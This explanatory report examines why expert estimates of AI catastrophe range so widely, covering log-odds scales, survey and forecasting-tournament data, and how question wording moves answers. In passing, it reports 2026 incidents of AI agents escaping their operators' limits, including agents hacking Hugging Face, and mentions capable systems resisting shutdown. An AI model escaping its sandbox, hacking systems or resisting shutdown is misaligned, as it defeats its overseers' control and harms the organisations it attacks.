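# Perceived controllability and the split in expert estimates of AI catastrophe

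## What do "doom", "utopia" and "controllability" mean in this debate?

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could destroy humanity. They often state their views as a probability, usually called p(doom), that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Published estimates range from almost zero to almost 100%. Many of the people who give them also describe the long-term future as either ruin or unprecedented prosperity, with little in between.

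Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies AI safety, gives one of the highest estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compared controlling a superintelligence (a system better than all humans in every domain) to building a perpetual motion machine. Accounts of his estimate differ. Business Insider reported 99.9% within the next hundred years, Fridman's introduction gave 99.99% "and many more nines", and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave 99%. His estimate remained high in 2026. The headline of VladTV's June interview, *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, gives 99.9%, as does International Business Times UK's October article, *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns*.

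Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, is at the other end. Field gives his estimate as effectively zero. On October 1, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. By then AI agents had escaped their operators' limits several times; in July, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". In Seoul eleven days later, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Neither man had changed his mind by late 2026.

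### Two meanings of "bimodal"

A distribution is bimodal when it has two separate peaks with fewer cases between them. Writers on AI risk use the word for two different things, which causes much confusion.

"Bimodal" can describe one person's outcome distribution, meaning the probabilities they assign to how good or bad the future will be. The essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* sketches a simplified version of a story common on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long debated AI risk. In this story, a hugely powerful AI arrives. If its makers have solved the alignment problem (roughly, how to give an AI goals that humans can live with), something close to utopia follows. If they haven't, everyone dies. On a plot of the future's value, from 0% to 100% of what it could be, most of the probability is therefore near the two ends. The author rejects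 this picture and puts substantial probability in the middle, because they expect a more gradual build-up, uneven machine abilities and a world that remains a compromise among many parties.

"Bimodal" can also describe the estimate distribution, the spread of many people's answers to the same probability question. Yampolskiy and LeCun are at opposite ends of it, but it takes a survey to find out whether enough others give similar answers to form two peaks.

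Each person's outcome distribution can have two peaks without the group's estimates of doom having two, and the reverse is also possible. If a hundred people all give doom a 50% chance and utopia a 50% chance, each person's outcome distribution has two sharp peaks, but their estimates of doom are identical. In another group of a hundred, fifty people might put doom at 1% and otherwise expect a future much like the present with better software, while the other fifty put doom at 99%. The group's estimates then have two peaks, but each person's outcome distribution has only one large peak. The average p(doom) is 50% in both groups, so an average cannot distinguish complete agreement from an even split.

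Surveys usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. In both imaginary groups it is again 50% (by convention, an evenly split group's median is halfway between the two middle answers). The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the ranked answers, from a quarter of the way up to three quarters, does show the difference. It is the single point 50% in the group that agrees, and runs from 1% to 99% in the divided group. But a wide range does not prove that two camps exist. Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% have an interquartile range of 25% to 75%, and so does a set in which half the people say 25% and half say 75%. Only the second set is polarized, in the sense that its answers cluster in opposed groups.

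### Why the scale matters

Percentages squeeze together the very small and the very large. On a chart running from 0% to 100%, a person who says 0.01% and a person who says 1% look like neighbors, although one of them thinks doom a hundred times likelier than the other does. Log-odds pull such answers apart. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which gives these conversions:

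| Probability | Odds, p/(1−p) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +4.6 |

Distance on the log-odds scale measures how much evidence a person would need to change their estimate. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is k times more likely if doom is coming than if it is not adds ln k to the log-odds. Moving from 10% to 50% takes evidence with a factor of 9, and moving from 1% to 99% takes a factor of about 9,800. The loose reporting of Yampolskiy's number matters because 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% correspond to log-odds of 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2. The gap between the first two is slightly wider than the gap between 10% and 50%. An estimate of exactly zero lies at minus infinity, where no finite amount of evidence could shift it, so a researcher who wants to plot it has to replace it with some small number.

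The choice of scale can create or remove a second peak. Suppose that people's log-odds follow a bell curve centered on zero. If its standard deviation exceeds √2, about 1.4, plotting the same answers as percentages produces a peak toward each end and a dip in the middle. Two peaks in a chart of percentages may therefore reflect two schools of thought, or one broad population of people with strong opinions.

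### What counts as doom, and by when

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and "existential" for harm from which humanity could never regain its full potential. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, with or without extinction. Most of the literature counts it as an existential catastrophe, but many people who hear the word "doom" think only of everybody dying.

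That difference is enough to make people appear to disagree. A comment on King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, describes an imaginary conversation between Alice and Bob. Alice says 90%, because she thinks disempowerment is very likely. Bob says 5%, because he takes the question to be about AI killing everyone, though he thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it as a worthwhile trade-off. Their answers are 85 points apart, but their estimates of disempowerment differ by only 5 points, with Bob's the higher.

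Real estimates also depend on what "doom" means. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published separate figures for different outcomes, two of which appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46% probability that humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up its future within that time. Either figure could fairly answer "what is your p(doom)?", though the second is more than twice the first.

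"Utopia" is even vaguer. Writers mostly mean a future close to the best that humanity could reach, but they seldom say how close. In the Fridman interview, Yampolskiy distinguished extinction from three other kinds of future: mass suffering, a loss of purpose because machines do everything better, and a life in which humans are safe but decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo". Respondents might disagree about whether a comfortable life without purpose or power is utopia or doom. They might also disagree about a future in which humans keep the solar system and live well in it while AI systems take the rest of the universe. On a strict reading of Ord's definition, this is an existential catastrophe because almost all of humanity's potential is gone, but many people would call it a good outcome. Anyone asking whether the middle of the outcome distribution is empty first has to decide how to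 classify such cases.

The deadline matters about as much as the event. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put extinction at over 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI, remarks that a 30% chance within five years is not an extreme position in some circles. Yampolskiy's figure covers a century; when Fridman asked for his probability, he first asked "What's the timeframe?" These numbers can't be compared directly because they cover different periods. If the risk stayed constant at 10% per decade, the total over a hundred years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The risk need not be constant, but the example shows that changing the deadline alone can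 greatly change an estimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which specifies neither an event nor a date.

Some people also give the probability of doom on the condition that superintelligence arrives, while others give the overall probability. One meaning of p(doom) that King lists is the chance that humans die shortly after superintelligence arrives, given that it does arrive. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving this century, and a 90% chance of being fatal if it does, can honestly report either 90% (conditional) or 9% (overall). Hinton's estimate also depends on whether he allows for the views of colleagues who worry less. His own assessment in 2024 was above 50%, but news reports usually cite the 10% to 20% that includes this allowance.

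### Three kinds of control

Perceived controllability is the extent to which someone believes a hazard can be prevented, limited or stopped. The definition leaves open who would do this, and for AI there are three candidates.

People may use "controllability" to mean their own control over the outcome, which a driver has to some degree and an airline passenger almost entirely lacks. Nearly everyone has very little personal control over AI, though people at the laboratories and in government have somewhat more. Gowers points out that even a small influence might be worth having, because if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Still, one person's actions barely change the odds, so differences in how much personal control people feel are mainly a matter of psychology and provide little evidence about the hazard.

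Control by institutions, or by humanity as a whole, is the power of governments, companies and treaties to prevent a disaster or halt the work that leads to it. A footnote to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* distinguishes people whose p(doom) is high because they think the world mostly cannot prevent catastrophe from those who think it can but won't. Both groups might report the same number, but a strong international agreement would give the second group much more reason to revise it.

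Technical controllability is the ability of developers to direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It is partly a matter of engineering fact. For example, engineers can test whether a sandbox, the closed environment in which they run a risky program, leaks. LeCun blamed the 2026 incidents on leaky, badly designed sandboxes, a fault that better design could fix. Yampolskiy also argues from failures but reaches the opposite conclusion. In his view, no AI system has yet been safe at the level of capability it displays, defenders must cover every weakness while an attacker needs only one, and with a superintelligence there is no second chance. Engineering facts can't fully settle the dispute because it concerns machines that do not exist yet, and the two men disagree about what today's failures imply for them.

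Survey questions can blur these kinds of control. Field asked 111 AI experts whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". An expert might disagree for a technical reason, that a capable system would resist being turned off, or for an institutional one, that a company with billions at stake would not turn it off.

Control is also part of what risk researchers call "dread", a cluster of ratings. When people judge a hazard uncontrollable, they also tend to judge it catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and frightening.

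### Candidate explanations for the split

Five explanations might account for such different estimates, and more than one may be true. The simplest is that the gap comes from how the estimates are measured. People may be answering different questions that go by the same name, or the response scale may produce clusters of answers that don't reflect clusters of opinion. If so, the gap should narrow once everyone is asked about the same event happening by the same date.

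The structure of outcomes might also help explain the split. Perhaps powerful AI would lead to something very good or very bad, with few stable states in between. That would justify each person in holding a two-peaked distribution over outcomes. It wouldn't create disagreement on its own, since a hundred people could all hold that distribution and all put the chance of doom at 50%. But it could magnify a disagreement. If a single question decides which extreme occurs, such as whether anyone can control a superintelligence, people who answer it differently will give very different estimates.

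Field reports that experts' beliefs cluster around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. If these differing premises drive their estimates of catastrophe, two experts who agreed to assume the same premise for the sake of argument should give similar estimates.

A psychological effect would be different: a feeling of dread or helplessness might raise an estimate, and a feeling of mastery might lower it, even if people's information stayed the same. Showing such an effect would require evidence that estimates shift with the feeling while the information stays fixed. A correlation between pessimism about control and a high p(doom) is not enough, because a person who has good reasons to think AI is uncontrollable should give a higher estimate.

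Finally, the estimates depend on who answers. People with strong views may be more likely to return a questionnaire, choose a career in AI safety or be invited to speak. Before introducing Yampolskiy in 2024, Fridman told his listeners that the engineers he talks to usually put the risk at 1% to 20%, and that it was also important to hear from people who put it at 70, 80 or 90%. An audience that learns about the debate from interviews chosen this way will hear from people at the ends of the range disproportionately often.

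## Do expert estimates fall into two camps?

Several teams have surveyed large groups, and their results look more like one population with a very wide range of opinion than like two camps. Interviews with only the most and least worried experts can't show how many people hold views in between. The survey evidence is weaker than the number of respondents suggests, though, partly because a single broad population can look like two on an ordinary percentage chart.

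### AI researchers in 2023

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at six leading venues for AI research. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 2,778 did, or 15% of those it contacted. The peer-reviewed paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, came out in October 2025.

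Nearly all the participants answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity: "extremely good" (for example, a rapid rise in human flourishing), good overall, roughly neutral, bad overall, and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Each answer roughly describes one person's outcome distribution. Everyone's answers for a single category together form an estimate distribution.

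The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9% because a minority gave much higher numbers. For extremely good outcomes the median was 10%. Someone who gave both median answers would have 85% left for the three milder outcomes. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey in which 524 researchers considered the same five outcomes. The medians, from best to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. The typical researcher in these surveys gave substantial probability to outcomes between the two extremes.

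Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. While 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% of these net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. These answers do not fit a field divided between people who expect utopia and people who expect doom, because each group would then give the opposite extreme almost no chance.

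These figures are good evidence against two camps that each rule out what the other expects, but weaker evidence about milder divisions. Slightly more than half of the net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, and 41% of the net pessimists gave extremely good ones less than a 5% chance, so many people do have one-sided expectations. Also, Grace and colleagues drew the line between net optimists and net pessimists afterwards, by comparing the probabilities that each person gave to good and bad outcomes. This method can divide a range of opinion into two groups even if there is no gap between them.

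Another question shows the distribution of estimates more directly. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of the participants for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median was again 5%. Using the published data, Kauk (2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*) calculated a mean of 16.2% and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. When Kauk put the same question to 241 large language models, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, and the standard deviation was a fifth of the researchers'.

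The researchers' answers cluster near zero, with no matching cluster near 100%. At least half are between 0% and 5%, and only about one in twenty is above 70%. There could still be a smaller cluster in the middle, most likely at 50%, which is a popular round number.

Opinions about the best pace of AI progress did not split into two camps either. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. "Somewhat slower" got 30% of the answers, the current speed 27% and "somewhat faster" 23%. Only 5% chose "much slower", and 16% chose "much faster". A yes-or-no question, by contrast, sorts people into two groups even if their views are similar. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues also cite, 36% agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least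 as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Those shares alone don't show whether the two groups held very different views or were mostly near the boundary between agreeing and disagreeing.

Polarization can also mean that two groups are moving further apart. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, opinion moved slightly the other way. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the average combined probability of the two extreme outcomes fell slightly. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues surveyed in 2023, but this probably explains little of the change, since researchers from those two venues answered much like the other respondents in 2023.

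All these answers are now three years old, and AI has changed enormously since. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on October 31, 2025, that she had run another edition in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon". That was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026, and in November Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the human benchmark. The survey is best read as a record of what researchers thought in 2023, since their estimates may have drawn apart or moved up or down together since then.

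### Superforecasters and AI experts in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dozens of possible events, including human extinction. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, selected for their accuracy in earlier contests, mostly on short-term questions. Participants made their own forecasts and wrote out their reasons, then discussed and revised the forecasts in teams.

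The institute rewarded accurate forecasts, which is difficult when the outcome won't be known until 2100. For questions about the years after 2030, it therefore scored people on how well they predicted the forecasts of the other participants. It counted AI as having caused extinction if AI killed everyone or cut the world's population below 5,000. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians:

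| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Whether the AI experts and superforecasters disagree more about the near or the distant future depends on whether one compares their estimates by ratio or by difference. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters', but the difference is only about 0.02 percentage points. For extinction by 2100, the ratio falls to 8 and the difference grows to 2.6 points.

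In percentage points, experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how dangerous the world is in general. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to close the gap.

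Estimates differ much more within each of these two groups than between their medians, so the groups don't form two camps. Excluding zeros, the highest superforecaster's estimate of AI extinction by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of this spread is invisible on a percentage chart, where half of the superforecasters fall between 0% and 0.38% and seem to agree. A logarithmic scale shows that some of those estimates differ by a factor of many thousands. Among the 29 AI experts, two gave extremely low estimates and the others were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The 15 experts on existential risk in general agreed most closely, but even their answers varied by a factor of ten or more.

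Across all the groups, 163 people forecast the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and seven said exactly zero. The middle 90% of the remaining answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. Forecasts of extinction by nuclear war were somewhat less scattered, and those from superforecasters roughly formed a single bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centered near one in a thousand.

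In log-odds, the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians for 2100, 0.38% and 3%, are −5.6 and −3.5, a gap of 2.1. Two bell curves of equal size and width form two peaks only if their centers are more than two standard deviations apart. For the two groups to form two peaks, each would therefore need a standard deviation below about 1.05, which would put two-thirds of its members within a factor of three of the group's typical odds. Estimates in both groups vary much more widely than that. The medians are also uncertain, especially the experts'. Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. Experts in this tournament were on average more worried than superforecasters, but a person's group was a poor guide to their estimate.

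### Existential-risk and AI safety leaders in 2026

People who work on existential risk for a living tend to give much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, with a second cluster at 50% and above that included nine people at 70% or more.

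These 59 answers come closer to forming two peaks than those in either the AI Impacts survey or the tournament. But the sample is small, and a bell curve in log-odds with the same quartiles would put about six people at 70% or above. About one in ten samples of this size drawn from that curve would have nine or more. Some of the spread also comes from the wording. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

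The summit sample also left out most of the range of opinion. Its lowest answer, 5%, equals the median among AI researchers in 2023, and nobody in the sample had a view like LeCun's, as expected at a meeting for people whose careers focus on these risks. Even if the cluster above 50% is real, it separates very worried people from worried ones. Pooling these 59 leaders with 59 outspoken skeptics would produce two clear peaks, but only because everyone else was left out.

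### How one peak can look like two

*Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)*, a post on LessWrong, describes the answers to an online poll about AI extinction as strongly bimodal. It argues that if people differed only in small ways about various probabilities, their answers would follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Two peaks would suggest that they use fundamentally different methods to estimate the risk.

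A reader replied that the poll did not show two camps. Respondents chose among four bands of probability, and the supposed peaks were the bands at the two ends. In log-odds, the bottom band extends to minus infinity and the top band to plus infinity, while the middle two have limited width. If opinions vary a lot, the end bands will collect many answers simply because they are so wide. The reader found the results consistent with a single normal curve in log-odds, with a mean of −2.5 (about 8% as a probability) and a standard deviation of 5, although slightly more answers fell below 1% than the curve would predict.

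A poll of such a population would appear to show a large camp of skeptics, a smaller camp of doomers and a thin middle, although by construction there is only one group. A probability of 10% has log-odds of −2.2, which is only 0.3 above the mean, or 0.06 standard deviations, so about 52% of people are below 10%. A probability of 90% has log-odds of +2.2, which is 4.7 above the mean, or 0.94 standard deviations, so about 17% are above 90%. The remaining 30% are spread over the 80 percentage points in between.

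Moving the edges of the bands makes the second peak disappear. Both rows of this table describe the same imaginary people:

| Edges between the bands | Lowest band | Lower middle | Upper middle | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 52% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| 1%, 50%, 99% | 34% | 35% | 23% | 8% |

However, the reply doesn't prove that there was only one group. Four bands give only three independent numbers, since the shares must add up to 100%, and fitting a mean and a standard deviation uses up two of them. That leaves one number to test the fit, so almost any broad curve would pass. The poll is consistent with one group, and probably with two as well.

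Small disagreements also need not produce a bell curve in percentages. Many people reach their p(doom) by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, for example that someone builds a superintelligence, that it has harmful goals, and that nobody stops it. With five steps, someone who gives each 50% ends up at about 3%, and someone who gives each 90% ends up at 59%. They differ by less than a factor of two at every step but by a factor of 19 in the result, even though they use the same method. When people multiply, their differences add up on a logarithmic scale, so a bell curve is more likely to appear on that scale.

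Statisticians call a distribution logit-normal if its log-odds follow a normal curve. Redrawing that curve in percentages multiplies its height at each probability p by 1/(p(1−p)), because a percentage point near 0% or 100% covers a longer stretch of log-odds than one in the middle. The multiplier is 4 at 50%, about 11 at 10% or 90%, and about 101 at 1% or 99%. If the curve is centered on even odds, its height falls on either side of 50% while the multiplier rises. When the standard deviation of the log-odds is above √2, the multiplier at first rises faster than the curve falls, so the chart has a peak on each side of 50%.

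Near the center, at log-odds x, the multiplier is about 4(1 + x²/4), and the bell curve is proportional to about 1 − x²/(2σ²), where σ is its standard deviation. Their product rises on both sides of the center if 1/4 is greater than 1/(2σ²), that is, if σ² is greater than 2. With a standard deviation of 2, for instance, the peaks are near 2% and 98%, although two-thirds of the people give answers between 12% and 88%.

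When a curve is centered away from even odds, a second peak appears only at a larger spread. With a median of 5%, as among the AI researchers in 2023, the standard deviation of the log-odds has to exceed about 2.5. The researchers' actual standard deviation seems to be just below this, at about 2.3. Their median has log-odds of −2.9 and their 95th percentile, 70%, has log-odds of 0.8, and on a normal curve those two points are 1.645 standard deviations apart. A curve with that spread would have one peak near 0% and a long tail.

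It also fits the other published figures fairly well. It implies a mean of about 15%, compared with the reported 16.2%, and a 5th percentile of 0.1%, which a respondent answering in whole numbers would enter as zero. This is only a rough check against a few summary figures, but it shows that a second group of researchers isn't needed to explain them.

### What a test for two groups would need

A proper test would need each person's exact answer, rather than counts in bands, to one question about one event with one deadline. The analyst would also have to choose the scale before looking at the results, since the same answers can have two peaks in percentages and one in log-odds. An answer of exactly zero has no finite log-odds. One solution is to count it as "somewhere below half a percent", because replacing it with an arbitrary tiny number could create a peak by itself.

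People also tend to give round numbers such as 5%, 10% or 50%, which creates small spikes that might be mistaken for clusters of opinion. Analysts can reduce this problem by treating each answer as a range, so that "10%" covers every value the person would plausibly have rounded to 10%.

The next step is to compare a model with a single population to one with two overlapping populations, each with its own center and spread. The two-group model will always fit at least as well, because it has five adjustable numbers (two means, two standard deviations and the share of people in one group) and a single normal curve has two. It should be preferred only if it fits much better than the extra flexibility would explain. The single curve must also be allowed to be skewed. In the forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of the nonzero answers extended about nine units of log-odds below the median but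 only four above it. A symmetric curve fits such data badly, so adding a second group would improve the fit even if there were only one skewed population.

Samples of 29 AI experts or 59 summit attendees are too small for such a comparison unless the groups differ greatly. The 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts' extinction question might be enough, and Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized data online, so anyone can run the comparison.

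Even if a two-group model fits the data well, the groups may not exist outside the model. The best confirmation would be to find the same groups in people's answers to a separate question, and to find them again in a new sample. A question about whether AI can be controlled is an obvious candidate, because the experts in Field's survey clustered around seeing AI as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent.

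## How much do wording and choice of respondents move the estimates?

A test for two groups makes the generous assumption that each answer records what the respondent believes. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, asked one sample of the public about human extinction in two ways, the medians differed by a factor of 750,000.

### Percentages or odds

The sample consisted of 912 college graduates. When the institute asked for percentages, their answers were close to the tournament experts'. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 6% for the experts. For extinction caused by AI, it was 2%, compared with 3% for the AI experts.

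In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The institute first showed them ten events for comparison, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median answer, by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds, with examples |
|---|---|---|
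| Extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

In log-odds, the first row is a fall from −2.9 to −16.5. That is a longer distance than the one between 1% and 99%.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so this experiment can't show which mattered more. A reader of its announcement proposed testing them separately by showing some people the same rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others the odds of ordinary events, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. Either change could plausibly have a large effect. People mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where the chances are neither tiny nor overwhelming, and "one in a million" used for lotteries. Both new medians are also close to the listed odds of becoming president, as one would expect if people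 had chosen their answers by comparison with the examples.

People can also misread the odds format ("1 in X"). *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but warns that readers sometimes take a larger X to mean a larger risk. Any respondent who made that mistake in the survey would have entered a very large number to report a high risk, and the answer would have been recorded as a very low one.

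The low answers are no more believable than the high ones. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 13,000 over 75 years, without counting nuclear weapons or AI. Humans may be much hardier than the average mammal, but 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower than that rate. Most respondents probably had no number in mind and made one up from cues in the question.

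One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be weaker in the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That seems right, but a weaker effect could still be enormous. If the AI experts' median had fallen by a factor of 10,000 instead of several hundred thousand, it would have gone from 3% to about 1 in 300,000.

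Wording does change AI researchers' answers to other questions. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to reach a 50% chance, and the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 or 40 years. Answers to the first question put the 50% point 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. The survey also asked some people when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation, which is nearly the same question. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

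If a survey's wording moved everyone's answers equally, it would shift the median without creating disagreement. In public debate, however, people choose how to express their estimates. LeCun has compared extinction by AI with extinction by asteroid, while Yampolskiy uses percentages with several nines. If skeptics tend to think in lottery odds and worried people in percentages, some of the gap between their numbers comes from that difference in format. This would do more to explain the very low estimates than the very high ones, because a change of format would not turn a mild concern into 99.9%.

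### When the part looks bigger than the whole

AI Impacts randomly gave each participant in its 2023 survey one of three questions about extinction. One of them mentions control:

| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
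| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third row makes sense, because a deadline can only lower a probability. The second row looks wrong. Every catastrophe caused by an inability to control AI is also caused by AI, so answers to the second question should be no higher than answers to the first. Anyone who thinks people might deliberately use AI to destroy humanity should give a lower answer to the second question.

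Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The four-point gap might also be due to chance. If the two wordings had the same effect, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in eleven (p ≈ 0.09, from a standard test on the published shares). Because the shares are rounded, the exact p-value could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.2. The ten-point gap between the second and third rows is far too big to be due to chance.

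The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% reflects the same four-point difference, so it is not stronger evidence. Respondents favor round numbers, and 5% is the next popular answer below 10%. The median is therefore 5% when 47% of them answer 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do. AI Impacts found the same two medians in 2022, which makes chance a slightly less likely explanation, though only 149 and 162 people answered the two questions that year.

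If the gap is real, psychology has two possible explanations. The first is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than a plainer event that includes it. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group about a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and another about an earthquake in California that causes such a flood. The earthquake version got higher estimates. "Human inability to control AI" may likewise get higher estimates than "future AI advances" because it suggests how a catastrophe would happen.

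The other explanation is unpacking. Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in 1994 that people judge how likely an event is from its description, and that spelling out part of a vague description makes the event seem more likely because it reminds them of possibilities they would have overlooked. If this is right, answers to the first, general question are too low, whereas the conjunction explanation implies that answers to the second, about loss of control, are too high. Listing several causes, such as misuse, war, accidents and loss of control, before asking the general question would help to distinguish the two explanations. If unpacking is responsible, the general estimate should then rise above the one for loss of control.

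Respondents could also read a question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" as taking the inability for granted and asking only what would follow. Someone who read it that way could reasonably give a higher number, and rewording the question to ask about both steps ("that humans will be unable to control AI, and that this will cause...") would lower the answers.

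The second row shows, at most, that talk of uncontrollable machines frightens people into slightly higher estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about one point lower with that wording to nine points higher. The wording could inflate estimates by more than the visible gap, because consistent respondents who worry about misuse would have put the second figure below the first, but nobody knows how much more.

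### What people mean by 5% or 50%

The drop in the public's estimate from 5% to 1 in 15 million suggests that AI researchers may also say "5%" when they mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts doubts this, because someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. And if 5% really meant less than 1%, it is unclear what the many people who typed 10% or 50% meant.

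These are good answers to a worry about rounding, but they are weaker against the possibility that respondents had no number in mind until the question gave them a scale. A scale from 0 to 100 could inflate answers of 5%, 10% and 50% alike. AI Impacts also argues that long reflection doesn't seem to shrink the estimates. Researchers who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. This is some evidence against the idea that 5% is a mistake people make before they have thought much about the issue, though the first group may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

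In research from 1999 onward, Baruch Fischhoff, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and their colleagues found that surveys often collect too many answers of 50 percent, and traced the excess to people who use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. The excess is greater when people supply their own number, as AI Impacts' respondents did by typing it in, than when they mark a point on a printed scale.

Such answers would distort the mean much more than the median. If one respondent in ten typed 50 to mean "don't know", those answers would contribute 5 points to the mean, which was 16.2% for AI Impacts' general extinction question. Dropping them would barely change the median. Removing the top tenth of answers makes the old 45th percentile the new median, and AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile of its extinction answers is 5%, the same as the median.

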